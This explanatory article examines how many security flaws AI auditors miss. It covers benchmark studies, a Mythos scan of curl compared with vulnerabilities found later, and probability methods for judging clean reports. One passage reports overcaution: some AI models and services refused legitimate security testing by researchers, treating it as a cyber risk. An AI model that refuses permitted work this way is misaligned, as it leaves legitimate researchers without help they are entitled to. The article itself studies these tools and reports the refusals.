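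Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, built a test of this kind called CWE-Trace. It contains 834 samples in 417 pairs from the Linux kernel, and keeps related functions and definitions together when a flaw depends on them. They tested eight models, mostly small open ones with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The best, CodeLlama, was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

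The models fail in different ways that the average doesn't show. The table below shows two models' results on the flaws from before 2025, scaled to 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 pieces of code.

| Model | Vulnerable code judged correctly | Patched code judged correctly | Total correct | Accuracy | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 961 | 45 | 1,006 | 50.3% | 39 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57 | 936 | 993 | 49.7% | 943 |

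DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini are equally accurate, but DeepSeek-R1 labels nearly all code vulnerable, while GPT-4.1-mini labels nearly all of it safe and misses 24 times as many flaws. Zibaeirad and Vieira measure this directional bias by subtracting the share of patched code judged correctly from the share of vulnerable code judged correctly. An unbiased model would score about zero. In this example, DeepSeek-R1 scores +91.6 percentage points and GPT-4.1-mini scores −87.9.

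A tool's recall is informative only alongside its rate of false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 had a recall of 96%, but it passed 39 of the vulnerable pieces of code and 45 of the patched ones, so it was almost as likely to approve code with the flaw as code without it.

Extra training changed the bias but did not remove it. Zibaeirad and Vieira trained Llama 3.1 on several collections of vulnerable code. After training on one collection, it flagged 90% of the older vulnerable samples, and after training on another, it flagged 1%. Overall accuracy was just under 50% both times. Telling the original models which type of flaw to look for made no difference on average.

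These results don't show how well today's AI auditors perform. GPT-4.1-mini dates from April 2025 and was a budget model even then. The auditors now on sale can open other files, search the project and run code, which none of the tested models could do.

### Agents that search a whole project

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to real use. Two general-purpose agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, examined whole projects that contained 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types. Both agents could search files and run commands but had no internet access. Static analysers examined the same code.

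| Tool | C and C++ flaws found (of 110) | Java flaws found (of 155) | All (of 265) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 65 (59%) | 127 (82%) | 192 (72%) |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 66 (60%) | 99 (64%) | 165 (62%) |
| CodeQL | 15 (14%) | 22 (14%) | 37 (14%) |

The agents found four to five times as many flaws as CodeQL, the best of the traditional tools that could handle both groups of languages. Claude Code still missed 28% of the flaws, and Codex missed 38%. The miss rate also varied a lot by type of flaw. Claude Code found 44 of 49 flaws that let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, but only 9 of 25 in which a program uses memory it has already released. The study's eight flaw types don't include missing ownership checks, so it has no miss rate for flaws like the one on the bills page.

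The number of flaws a tool finds depends on more than the model it uses. With GPT-5.4, Codex found 66 of the 110 C and C++ flaws. RepoAudit, a research tool that leads a language model through a fixed series of steps, found 2 with the same model. A customer would therefore learn very little about what a product misses from a supplier's statement that it "uses GPT-5.4".

In C and C++, 40 of Codex's 44 misses and 40 of Claude Code's 45 happened because the agent either did not recognise one of the project's important functions or recognised it but never looked at the place where the code misused it. In one case, the program reserved memory through a function called `nlmsg_new` and, on one path, never released it. Both agents searched the file, which was more than 17,000 lines long, for likely function names, but neither identified `nlmsg_new`. The flaws the agents missed tended to be in larger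 files.

Li and colleagues then gave the tools a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, and repeated the test on the 50 flaws of this kind. Codex's recall rose from 68% to 90%, Claude Code's from 80% to 96%, and CodeQL's from 6% to 56%. Many misses are therefore avoidable if someone who knows the project supplies this information or the auditor collects it first.

The researchers also ran the tools on the current versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, to see how many warnings were false. Codex gave about two warnings per project, of which 9% were false in C and C++ and 32% in Java. Claude Code gave five or six per project, of which 74% were false in C and C++ and 82% in Java. Codex did most of the sorting into true and false, which may have favoured its own reports, although the researchers checked 621 of its decisions by hand and agreed with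 94%. A developer who saw only these false alarms might easily prefer Codex, and could not tell from them that it had missed more of the known flaws than Claude Code did.

### Single functions and live websites

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, tested six leading models from spring 2026 in two ways. In one, a model read a single function and judged whether it was vulnerable. The test used 150 functions in C, Java and Python, about half of them harmless.

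| Model | Recall | Harmless functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 46% |
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 74% | 33% |

All six models flag vulnerable functions much more often than harmless ones, which the models in CWE-Trace could not do. Part of the difference may come from the code, since flaws in the Linux kernel are notoriously hard to detect. The researchers' own company, SuperIntel, also entered a specialised model, which did best overall, with 85% recall and 10% false alarms. Because SuperIntel ran the test, its win deserves some scepticism, though this affects the ranking more than the rival models' figures.

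Sonnet 4.6 found 92% of the flaws in the single-function test and 72% in the project-scale study. The flaws and the scoring differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a lower figure for whole projects. An auditor with a whole project must first find the right function, which the single-function test provides, and the failure with `nlmsg_new` shows how that search can go wrong. High recall on isolated functions is therefore a poor guide to what a clean report on a whole program means.

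In the other test, agents attacked five purpose-built websites with 118 known flaws, without seeing the source code. This resembles what Anna did. Claude Code found 17 flaws with only its built-in abilities, 36 with a browser and a tool for intercepting web traffic, and 83 when it also had written testing procedures for each type of flaw. (The paper's summary gives success rates of 4–8% and 10–19% for the first two arrangements, which are lower than its own counts imply.) For flaws like the one on the bills page, the procedure is much like the two-customer test an auditor could run on the electricity company's site. Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 48 flaws with the same procedures, because it strayed from the task in long runs and began to test pages at random.

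SuperIntel designed both the websites and the procedures, so the procedures may work better on these websites than on others. Still, the procedures have a large effect. An auditor's miss rate seems to depend at least as much on how methodically it works as on which model it uses.

GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security tests in two or three runs out of five. When the researchers tried to include Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos, the services repeatedly denied their requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. Such restrictions make it harder for outsiders to measure how often the strongest models miss flaws.

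### Newer models and remembered flaws

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these studies, so the miss rates of 28% and 38% probably overstate how much the best auditors of late 2026 miss. Models have improved quickly on related tasks, as measured by CyberGym and the attack-writing benchmark described earlier. But an auditor with 85% recall would still miss 3 of every 20 flaws.

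High scores on known flaws may partly reflect memorisation. A CVE usually comes with a public description and fix, and both can end up in a model's training data. The model may then recognise the flaw from training. This problem, called contamination, makes measured recall higher than it would be on unpublished flaws. The effect would be especially misleading in a security audit, whose main purpose is to find flaws that are not yet public.

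One way to check for memorisation is to compare results on flaws published before and after a model's training. Zibaeirad and Vieira found practically no difference, with their eight models averaging 44.3% accuracy on flaws from before 2025 and 44.7% on those from 2025. For 84% of the flaws that appear both in their test and in public collections used for training, the vulnerable function itself was missing from the collection or attached to a different flaw, so there was little for a model to memorise. This is reassuring about those models, but they could hardly do the task. The result may not carry over to larger models, which memorise more and can make better use of what they memorise.

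The project-scale study is more exposed to this problem. Its 265 flaws come from existing collections, and both agents' models were trained on data up to August 2025, which probably included at least some of the repairs. Blocking internet access prevents an agent from looking up the repairs but doesn't remove what its model learned about them in training.

*ZeroDayBench* avoids contamination by testing agents on 22 new critical vulnerabilities in open-source programs, which they must both find and repair. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet solve the tasks on their own. This result can't be used as a miss rate for current auditors, because all three models are older than the agents in the project-scale study and repairing a flaw is harder than reporting it. It does suggest some caution about scores on familiar flaws.

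### The flaws nobody has found

A more basic problem with all of these figures is that researchers can count misses only among flaws that somebody has found. Undiscovered flaws may be quite different, and they are the ones that matter to a company with a clean report. Hassler and colleagues accept that no benchmark of real flaws can correct for this, since "the distribution of undiscovered vulnerabilities in the wild is unknowable".

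Testing tools on known flaws can make the tools look better than they are. People find easy flaws sooner than hard ones, so known flaws are probably easier to find than those that remain. Known flaws also reflect the methods people used to find them. If fuzzers found most of the known flaws in a program, another fuzzer will do well on them, but its score will be little evidence of how well it finds flaws that cause no crash.

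But the bias can also make a tool look worse than it is. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its developers run an analyser before the release. It reports 60, which the developers fix. Attackers and researchers later find the other 40, which enter the CVE register. Anyone who tests the same analyser on those 40 will measure a recall of 0%, although it found 60% of the flaws. Hassler and colleagues doubt that this happened much in their seven programs. Their five analysers produced about 44,000 warnings on those programs, which suggests the developers had not been using such tools. The problem will grow as more projects run AI auditors before each release, because published flaws will increasingly be those that the auditors missed.

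Despite this objection, the studies are solid evidence that every kind of tool misses many real flaws. If a tool overlooks a vulnerability that attackers could have used, the miss counts however the researchers found the example. The studies are also solid evidence that agents outperform static analysers on the same set of flaws, at least for the types of flaw tested. However, they cannot provide a miss rate for a particular program, such as the electricity company's website.

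Planting flaws in code would give researchers a known total, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers can also keep an auditor's report and compare it with what people later find in the same code, which the public audit of curl allows.

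## A clean AI report on curl, checked against later findings

curl is a free program for transferring files over the internet, and its library, libcurl, does the same job inside other programs. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimates that libcurl runs in thirty billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions. On 6 May 2026, somebody with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use at the time, scanned curl's code and sent the maintainers a report. It listed five vulnerabilities and marked nearly everything else "clean". curl publishes every vulnerability it confirms, along with the versions affected, so outsiders can check what the scan missed.

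### What Mythos examined

Stenberg later published the full log, *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06*, under his username, bagder. The scan covered the 178,000 lines of code in the library and the command-line program. The log opens with a prediction that Mythos would probably find nothing in the most heavily used parts of curl, because years of fuzzing and auditing had already covered them. Mythos therefore concentrated on recent changes, obscure protocols, error handling and interactions between features.

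Mythos first read about 55 files line by line, some 64,000 lines or 36% of the total, and searched the whole library for risky patterns. In this phase it found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. It then sorted curl's 188 published CVEs into eight types and looked for the same mistakes elsewhere in the code. Finally, it extended the searches that had worked and ran some experiments. In one, it built curl with five encryption libraries and presented each with the same seven certificates.

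A finding had to meet five criteria to count as confirmed. For example, Mythos had to trace the dangerous value back to outside input, make sure that no earlier check in the code stopped it, and state the exact consequence. The criteria appear in the log under the heading "no false positives", but criteria this strict can also exclude real flaws.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, one accepted

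curl's security team spent some hours on the five findings and accepted one, as Stenberg (2026) reported on 11 May in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team judged the last to be an ordinary bug.

The accepted flaw concerns connections that start unencrypted and then switch to encryption, which is common in email. libcurl keeps connections open so that later transfers can reuse them. If one transfer doesn't check the server's identity, it could connect to an attacker impersonating the server. A later transfer that requires the check could reuse that connection, and the check would never run. The curl project published this flaw in June as CVE-2026-8286 and rated it low severity.

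Mythos had recommended reporting this flaw last of the five. It had confirmed the flaw only by reading the code, but had demonstrated two of the rejected findings by running it. In one demonstration, a transfer with a key that the server did not accept went through on a connection that another user had opened. This showed that the behavior occurs, but not that it breaks a rule curl is meant to keep, and curl's maintainers decided that it does not.

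The report also described bugs that Mythos did not classify as vulnerabilities. Stenberg counted about twenty bugs in all and said they were well explained, with "barely any false positives".

### Flaws in areas marked "clean"

curl had released version 8.20.0 on 29 April, a week before the scan. The table matches areas that Mythos marked clean to flaws that curl later confirmed in that version, using curl's vulnerability data and its list of flaws in 8.20.0.

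| Area marked clean | Flaw published later | Severity | Versions affected | In the scanned code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSocket (two-way web connections) | CVE-2026-11586: automatic replies to a server's "ping" messages can use up memory | Low | 8.16.0–8.20.0 | Very probably |
| HTTP/2 | CVE-2026-10536: curl uses freed memory after an application sets priorities between transfers, then resets and closes one | Low | 7.88.0–8.20.0 | Very probably |
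| HTTP/2 | CVE-2026-18924: curl can use freed memory after a server sends a file nobody asked for | Low | 7.44.0–8.21.0 | Yes |
| QUIC (the transport beneath HTTP/3) | CVE-2026-11352: empty packets keep curl busy in a loop | Low | 8.18.0–8.20.0 | Very probably |
| TFTP (a simple file-transfer protocol) | CVE-2026-92389: a server can turn a download into an upload and receive data left from another transfer | Low | 7.15.0–8.22.0 | Yes |
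| FTP | CVE-2026-92388: a failed directory listing can lead curl to use freed memory | Low | 7.21.0–8.22.0 | Yes |
| IMAP (email) | CVE-2026-87864: the end of an uploaded message can run as commands on the mail server | Low | 7.30.0–8.21.0 | Yes |
| Authentication methods | CVE-2026-11856: curl sends one site's login data to another under the Digest method | Medium | 7.10.6–8.20.0 | Very probably |

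Mythos scanned a development version from between 8.20.0 and 8.21.0, so a flaw in both releases was also in the scanned code. The flaws marked "very probably" were in 8.20.0 but not in 8.21.0, which came out on 24 June. The curl project is unlikely to have fixed them in the week before the scan, because it reserved the number CVE-2026-10536 for one of them only on 1 June, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), and the other three have higher numbers.

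Some flaws in the table are harder to match to a file than others, because curl's records describe the faulty feature and not the source file. The TFTP flaw is in the code that tracks the state of a transfer, and Mythos recorded that it had fully read several parts of the TFTP file. The match is less certain for the first HTTP/2 flaw. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* says the error occurs during the final cleanup of a transfer, so the mistake may lie outside the file that Mythos marked clean. The Digest flaw may also involve several files. Mythos had checked that curl doesn't pass passwords to another site when it follows a redirect, but this leak happens when an application uses the same libcurl handle (the object that holds a transfer's settings) for two sites in turn.

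"Clean" often covered fewer kinds of flaw than a reader might assume. Mythos's notes on TFTP are mostly about whether a server could make curl write past the end of a block of memory. The flaw found later is that curl accepts the wrong kind of reply, which involves no such error. By November, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and Stenberg attributes only 14 of them to mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. A program with no memory-safety flaws could therefore still have many others. Three rows of the table show that curl had memory-safety flaws too.

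### Code that Mythos read and misjudged

Mythos missed some vulnerabilities in code it had examined closely. One involves web addresses that end in a dot, such as "example.com.", which leads to the same site as "example.com". Mythos found that curl's cookie code kept the dot where other parts of curl removed it, but classified this as harmless because it "only narrows matches". In June the curl project published CVE-2026-8924, a vulnerability that lets a malicious server use a trailing dot to set cookies that curl then sends to unrelated sites. The dot bypasses curl's check against the Public Suffix List, a list of endings such as "co.uk" under which unrelated people can register names.

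Mythos also checked whether libcurl compares all the relevant encryption settings before it reuses a connection. It recorded the settings for a client's private key as tied to the client's certificate, which libcurl does compare. But libcurl could reuse a connection even though the private-key settings had changed. This flaw, CVE-2026-8932, had been in curl for about 25 years, since version 7.7. Mythos also recorded that libcurl compared all seven flags in another group of settings. CVE-2026-80231 is a failure to respect one of those flags, the one that controls whether curl trusts the operating system's own list of certificate authorities.

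A list of the files an auditor opened would not have revealed these errors. The log does, because it includes Mythos's reasons.

### One flaw out of 46

After the June release, curl listed 18 flaws in version 8.20.0. The scan had reported one of them, so its estimated recall was:

1/18 = 5.6%

By the time curl had released version 8.23.0 in October, curl's vulnerability table listed 46 flaws in 8.20.0:

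1/46 = 2.2%

The estimate fell because people found more flaws in the old code, although neither that code nor the scan had changed. Each newly found old flaw adds to the total, while Mythos's count stays at one. Further discoveries can only lower the estimate, so the scan's true recall is probably below 2.2%.

This assumes that the curl project judged the five findings correctly. If it had accepted them all, Mythos would have found 5 of 50 known flaws, or 10%. A few of the 46 may also have been absent from the scanned code, but not enough to change the conclusion.

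The same table lists only published flaws, and it shows none for version 8.23.0, released on 14 October. Two days later, Stenberg's weekly email mentioned another five confirmed vulnerabilities that the team had yet to deal with.

The 2.2% figure probably understates Mythos's recall on software in general. AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had already examined curl, leading to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg thinks a dozen or more of the findings became CVEs. If Mythos had gone first, it would probably have found many of those flaws, since they were easier to find than the ones that remained.

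The 46 flaws also took far more work to find than one scan. Thirty of them date from version 8.8.0 or earlier, and the curl project credits 17 of these 30 to researchers at AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. AISLE's engineers worked on curl for about a year. Given enough time, AI-assisted researchers could therefore find many of the flaws that Mythos missed. A second Mythos scan might also have found some of them, but only one run is public, so nobody can tell how much its results vary.

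### The OSS Scanner report of November 2026

At the end of October, curl joined Anthropic's free scanning service. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities, which the service rated as one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. It also reported 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on the 45:

| Verdict | Findings |
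|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The fix proposed for the finding in the last row would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described. Even so, 41 of the 45 findings identified something worth fixing. Stenberg considers the reports good but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently begun to reject more of the least serious reports, which contributed to the 11% acceptance rate.

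The November scan is further evidence that the short list in May did not mean few flaws were left. Between the two scans, curl published and fixed about fifty more vulnerabilities, and a scanner from the same company still found five. The November scan can't be treated as a repeat of the May test, because Anthropic does not seem to say which model OSS Scanner uses. The May scan also did not necessarily miss all five, since some may be in newer code.

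The worst curl flaw of the year, CVE-2026-92392, also can't safely be counted as a miss, because it entered curl after version 8.8.0, possibly after the May scan. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner in September. When curl uploads a file over HTTP/2, a malicious server can make it use freed memory and, in rare conditions, run the attacker's code. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, explains that curl rated the flaw high and not critical partly because the upload must be roughly the right size and the attacker must predict how curl's memory is laid out. An attempt would most likely just crash the program.

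### How serious the misses were

The curl project rated at least 33 of the 46 flaws as low severity and at least five as medium. Many depend on unusual circumstances. CVE-2026-10536, for example, requires an option that the project describes as extremely rarely used, and it does not affect the command-line program.

Other organisations sometimes give much higher ratings. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the same flaw 9.8 out of 10, or "critical". Ratings also differ for CVE-2026-8926, another flaw in an area that Mythos marked clean. It can make curl take the wrong user's password from a file of stored logins. The curl project rates it low, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8926* lists a score of 4.8 from Red Hat and 9.1 from the CVE register.

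curl's ratings are probably the better guide for most users, because the maintainers know how rarely people use each feature. But a company whose own program relies on a rare feature could be at more risk than a low rating suggests. For a typical user, the scan's misses were numerous but mostly not very dangerous.

### What readers concluded

Several parts of the log make its limits clear. It gives the number of lines read, records each negative result and lists two questions that Mythos could not settle. But according to its summary, the lack of memory-safety findings is "consistent with" curl's long history of testing, and curl's defences close off the types of bug that an auditor would normally find in a program of this size. Someone who read only the summary could easily take this to mean that curl had few such flaws left.

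Most readers in May had even less information, because Stenberg didn't add a link to the full log until 2 July. His post quoted the summary and agreed that Mythos had "correctly found no problems" in HTTP/1, encryption and the handling of web addresses. That judgment proved premature in September, when curl published CVE-2026-80230, a flaw in how it checks a server's encryption key. If an application told curl to accept only one particular key but also turned off the usual certificate checks, curl could accept a server that presented no certificate. The flaw had existed since version 7.45.0.

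However, Stenberg wrote that the bugs reported in curl were "absolutely not the last bugs to find", and that more reports had arrived while he was drafting the post. He drew a sharper conclusion about Mythos, whose reputation he attributed mainly to marketing.

One commenter on the post wrote that the absence of critical findings "speaks very highly" of curl, while several others took the short list as a sign that Mythos was overrated. Another, who claimed no expertise, asked whether the scan might not have used Mythos as thoroughly as it could have. The later discoveries at least partly support that suspicion. curl may still deserve its good reputation, but the evidence for that is its long record of testing and repair, and one more scan with few findings added little to that record.

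There is no sign that anyone at curl relaxed because of the scan. The maintainers kept using other tools and accepting reports, except throughout July, when they refused new vulnerability reports because the volume had exhausted them. According to AISLE (2026), which competes with Anthropic, Stenberg's post prompted a wave of new research into curl, and the June release came with 18 CVEs, a record at the time.

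## How much a clean report should lower the estimate of risk

Readers of the Mythos scan of curl drew opposite conclusions from its short list of findings. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a clean report should lower the estimate of risk. The calculation requires three numbers: the chance, as estimated before the audit, that the code has a serious flaw; the chance that the auditor would miss one; and the chance that code without one would get a clean report.

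Suppose the manager of the electricity company puts the chance that its website has a serious flaw at 60%. The auditor misses such a flaw 30% of the time. It gives flawless code a clean report 80% of the time and raises a false alarm otherwise. Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a clean report with a flaw ÷ chance of a clean report without one)

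odds after = (60 ÷ 40) × (30 ÷ 80) = 1.5 × 0.375 = 0.5625

Odds of 0.5625 correspond to a probability of 0.5625 ÷ 1.5625, or 36%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such websites, 600 have a serious flaw, and 180 of those get a clean report. Of the 400 without a serious flaw, 320 get a clean report. So 180 of the 500 clean reports, or 36%, are wrong.

The multiplier, 0.375, is called the likelihood ratio. The closer it is to 1, the less a clean report should change the estimate. For DeepSeek-R1, which flagged nearly everything in the paired tests, the ratio was 39/45, or 0.87, so a clean report from it would lower the manager's estimate only from 60% to 57%.

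The starting estimate matters just as much. After a clean report from the original auditor, a manager who started at 20% should lower the estimate to 9%, and one who started at 90% should lower it to 77%. Two people can therefore interpret the same report correctly and still disagree about whether the website is safe.

### A second clean report

Suppose the manager orders a second audit, from a supplier whose auditor has the same error rates, and it also finds nothing. If the two auditors err independently, the manager multiplies the odds by 0.375 again, which lowers them to 0.21 and the chance of a serious flaw to about 17%. But if the second auditor misses the same flaws and raises the same false alarms as the first, its clean report was certain in advance, and the estimate stays at 36%.

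Two audits are independent only if the flaws one auditor misses are no harder than average for the other to find, which is unlikely. In the attack-writing benchmark of Lee and colleagues, Codex failed on 9 of the 29 SpiderMonkey flaws that Claude Code had solved (31%), but on 49 of the 75 that Claude Code had failed to solve (65%). Writing an attack is not the same as auditing, but if the manager's second auditor missed 65% of the flaws that the first had missed, its clean report would lower the estimate only from 36% to 31%.

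Auditors miss the same flaws partly because some flaws are hard to find and partly because language models learn from much of the same public code. Two auditors may also work from the same mistaken threat model or skip the same large file. Repeating a scan with the same model probably adds less assurance than scanning with a different model. Changing the method may add more than either, as the comparison of fuzzers with static analysers suggests.

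Whether the probability of a serious flaw is 36% or 17% can change whether a manual review is worth paying for. Suppose that attackers have a 10% chance of exploiting a serious flaw within a year, that the loss would be €2 million, and that a review costs €30,000 and would catch 70% of such flaws. After one clean report, the expected loss is 36% × 10% × €2 million = €72,000. The review would prevent 70% of that, about €50,000, which is more than it costs. After two independent clean reports, it would save only about €24,000, and the manager could reasonably cancel it. If the second report merely repeated the first, the probability would still be 36%, and the review would still be worth paying for.

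### From one flaw to many

A real program may have dozens of vulnerabilities. Suppose similar programs have ten on average, according to the company's records, and the number per program follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at a known average rate. If the auditor has a recall of 70% and finds each flaw independently of the others, it will report seven flaws and miss three on average.

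In this model, the number of flaws an audit reports is independent of the number it misses, so a clean report does not lower the expected number of misses, which is still three. The chance that no flaws remain is e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%. A clean report is a matter of luck and happens in about one in 1,100 audits.

The result is very different if nobody knows how good the programmers are. Suppose the average number of flaws is itself uncertain and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten. The weight given to an average of *m* is then proportional to e<sup>−0.1*m*</sup>. The chance of a clean report at that average is e<sup>−0.7*m*</sup>, and multiplying the two gives e<sup>−0.8*m*</sup>. After a clean report, the average therefore follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The auditor misses 30% of flaws, so the expected number remaining is 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375,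 and the chance that none remains is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%.

A clean report is never direct evidence about the flaws the auditor missed, but it can be indirect evidence when the manager doesn't already know how careful the programmers are. The report is then evidence that they are careful, and careful programmers leave fewer flaws of every kind, including those the auditor cannot see. If the manager already knows how careful they are, a clean report from an equally good auditor is less reassuring.

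The same reasoning applies to an audit that does find flaws, even after the company repairs them all:

| Flaws reported and repaired | Expected number left, known average | Expected number left, uncertain average | Chance that none is left, uncertain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.4 | 73% |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 8% |
| 15 | 3 | 6 | 0.6% |

When the average number of flaws is uncertain, a long list of repaired flaws is a bad sign about the rest of the code. The repairs still help, because those flaws would otherwise be there too.

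The 73% figure depends on a starting belief that the program had a 9% chance of containing no flaws. That was hardly plausible for curl, which had 188 published vulnerabilities before Mythos scanned it, so curl was closer to the first case. The figure also assumes that the audit worked. If there was a 1% chance that it silently failed and examined nothing, as happened in some of the Semgrep runs, a clean report raises that chance to 7.5%, because a failed audit always produces a clean report and a working one does so only one time in eight here. The expected number of flaws left then rises from 0.4 to 1.1. With a known average of ten flaws, the same clean report would make it 92% likely that the audit had failed.

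### Estimating the remainder from two audits

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake, can estimate the number of remaining flaws without requiring a starting belief. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch more. The share of marked fish in the second catch is roughly the share of the lake's fish that they caught the first time.

Suppose one auditor finds 30 real flaws and another finds 20, with 12 in common. The second auditor found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, then its 20 findings imply a total of 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. In general:

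estimated total = first auditor's findings × second auditor's findings ÷ findings in common

The two auditors have found 38 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain.

The estimate is too low when the same flaws are easy for both auditors to find. A program might have 50 easy flaws, of which each auditor finds 80%, and 100 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each auditor would report about 50 flaws, with about 33 in common. The formula would then give a total of 76, about half the true total of 150. Together the auditors would have found 67, so the company would expect nine more when 83 remain. If neither auditor could find any of the hard flaws, the estimate would leave them out.

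Capture-recapture can be tested on real flaws in SpiderMonkey, because Lee and colleagues knew that their collection contained 104. Codex solved 46 and Claude Code solved 29, with 20 in common, so the method estimates a total of 46 × 29 ÷ 20 ≈ 67. Together they solved 55, which would leave 12 unsolved, but the true number was 49.

Auditors with opposite strengths cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. In Hassler and colleagues' data, the fuzzers found 43 flaws and the analysers 40, with only 10 in common, which gives a capture-recapture estimate of 172 flaws when there were 112. Generous scoring of the analysers may account for some of the excess. Two AI auditors are probably more like the agents on SpiderMonkey than like a fuzzer and an analyser, so a company that uses capture-recapture on their reports should treat the result as a minimum.

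### New species and failure-free testing

*STADS* (2018), by the computer scientist Marcel Böhme, applies an idea from ecology to fuzzing. It treats each input that a fuzzer tries as an animal caught in a forest, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as reaching a certain line of code, as a species. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to discover. A formula by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next input will show a new species as the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs so far.

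If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and five lines of code have been reached only once, the chance that the next input does something new is about five in a million. Triggering an undiscovered vulnerability would count as something new, so this is also roughly an upper limit on the chance that the next input triggers one. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would find something new after about three minutes.

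Modern fuzzers build on their earlier discoveries, which makes further discoveries more likely and the risk harder to estimate. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the simple formulas can badly understate the risk for such fuzzers, and they proposed corrections.

A similar count would work for repeated AI scans. Suppose ten scans produce 60 correct reports, counting repeats, and 15 of the flaws appear in only one scan. About a quarter (15/60) of the correct reports in an eleventh scan should then describe new flaws. This estimate helps in deciding whether another scan is worth running, but it predicts only what the same auditor would find under the same conditions. If the auditor never detects a certain type of flaw, the estimate can fall to zero while flaws of that type remain.

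Even a long run of testing without a failure is limited evidence that software will keep working. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini studied this problem for safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If nobody knows in advance how reliable a program is, and it runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). For an equally long second period, that is only 50%. Critical aircraft systems are supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing could not demonstrate such reliability, even when combined with other kinds of evidence.

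The formula is closely related to the example with the uncertain average. An auditor with 70% recall has in effect covered 70% of the ground without finding a flaw, and the chance that the other 30% is also clear is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3) = 70%, almost the same as the 73% above. But running without failure is good evidence about ordinary use and weaker evidence about security, because attackers deliberately search for inputs that ordinary users never enter.

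### Whether repeated scans can exhaust a program's flaws

Mozilla, which makes the browser Firefox, reached a much more hopeful conclusion in April 2026. Firefox 150 had just come out with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argued that a program's defects "are finite" and that "we can finally find them all", words that The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* attributes to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer. The full argument needs a third premise, which Mozilla left mostly implicit:

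1. Firefox contains a finite number of vulnerabilities.
2. AI auditors can find each of them.
3. Developers repair vulnerabilities faster than new ones appear.

If all three conditions hold for long enough, repeated scans will eventually leave nothing to find, and a clean report on Firefox will mean that it has no vulnerabilities.

The first premise is true of any single version, because a finite program can contain only finitely many mistakes. But the number may be very large, and the scan of Firefox was itself a reason to raise the estimate, because finding so many flaws in a heavily tested browser is evidence that it had more. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Of the 271 that Mythos found for Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, which means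 that ordinary browsing could trigger them. Mozilla assigns this rating by symptoms such as corrupted memory and does not usually check whether an attack would work, so some of these may be harmless in practice. Some of the bugs it fixed were 15 or 20 years old, and some had escaped years of fuzzing.

In support of the second premise, Mozilla says that in its experience Mythos can find every category of flaw that human researchers find, at every level of complexity. This is impressive, but the miss rates in earlier sections show that a model can find some flaws of a type and miss others. Mozilla adds that Mythos has found nothing that an elite researcher could not have found, and takes this as a sign that future models will not uncover wholly new kinds of flaw. But a flaw that neither people nor Mythos can find would be missing from both sets of findings, which is also why capture-recapture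 estimates are too low.

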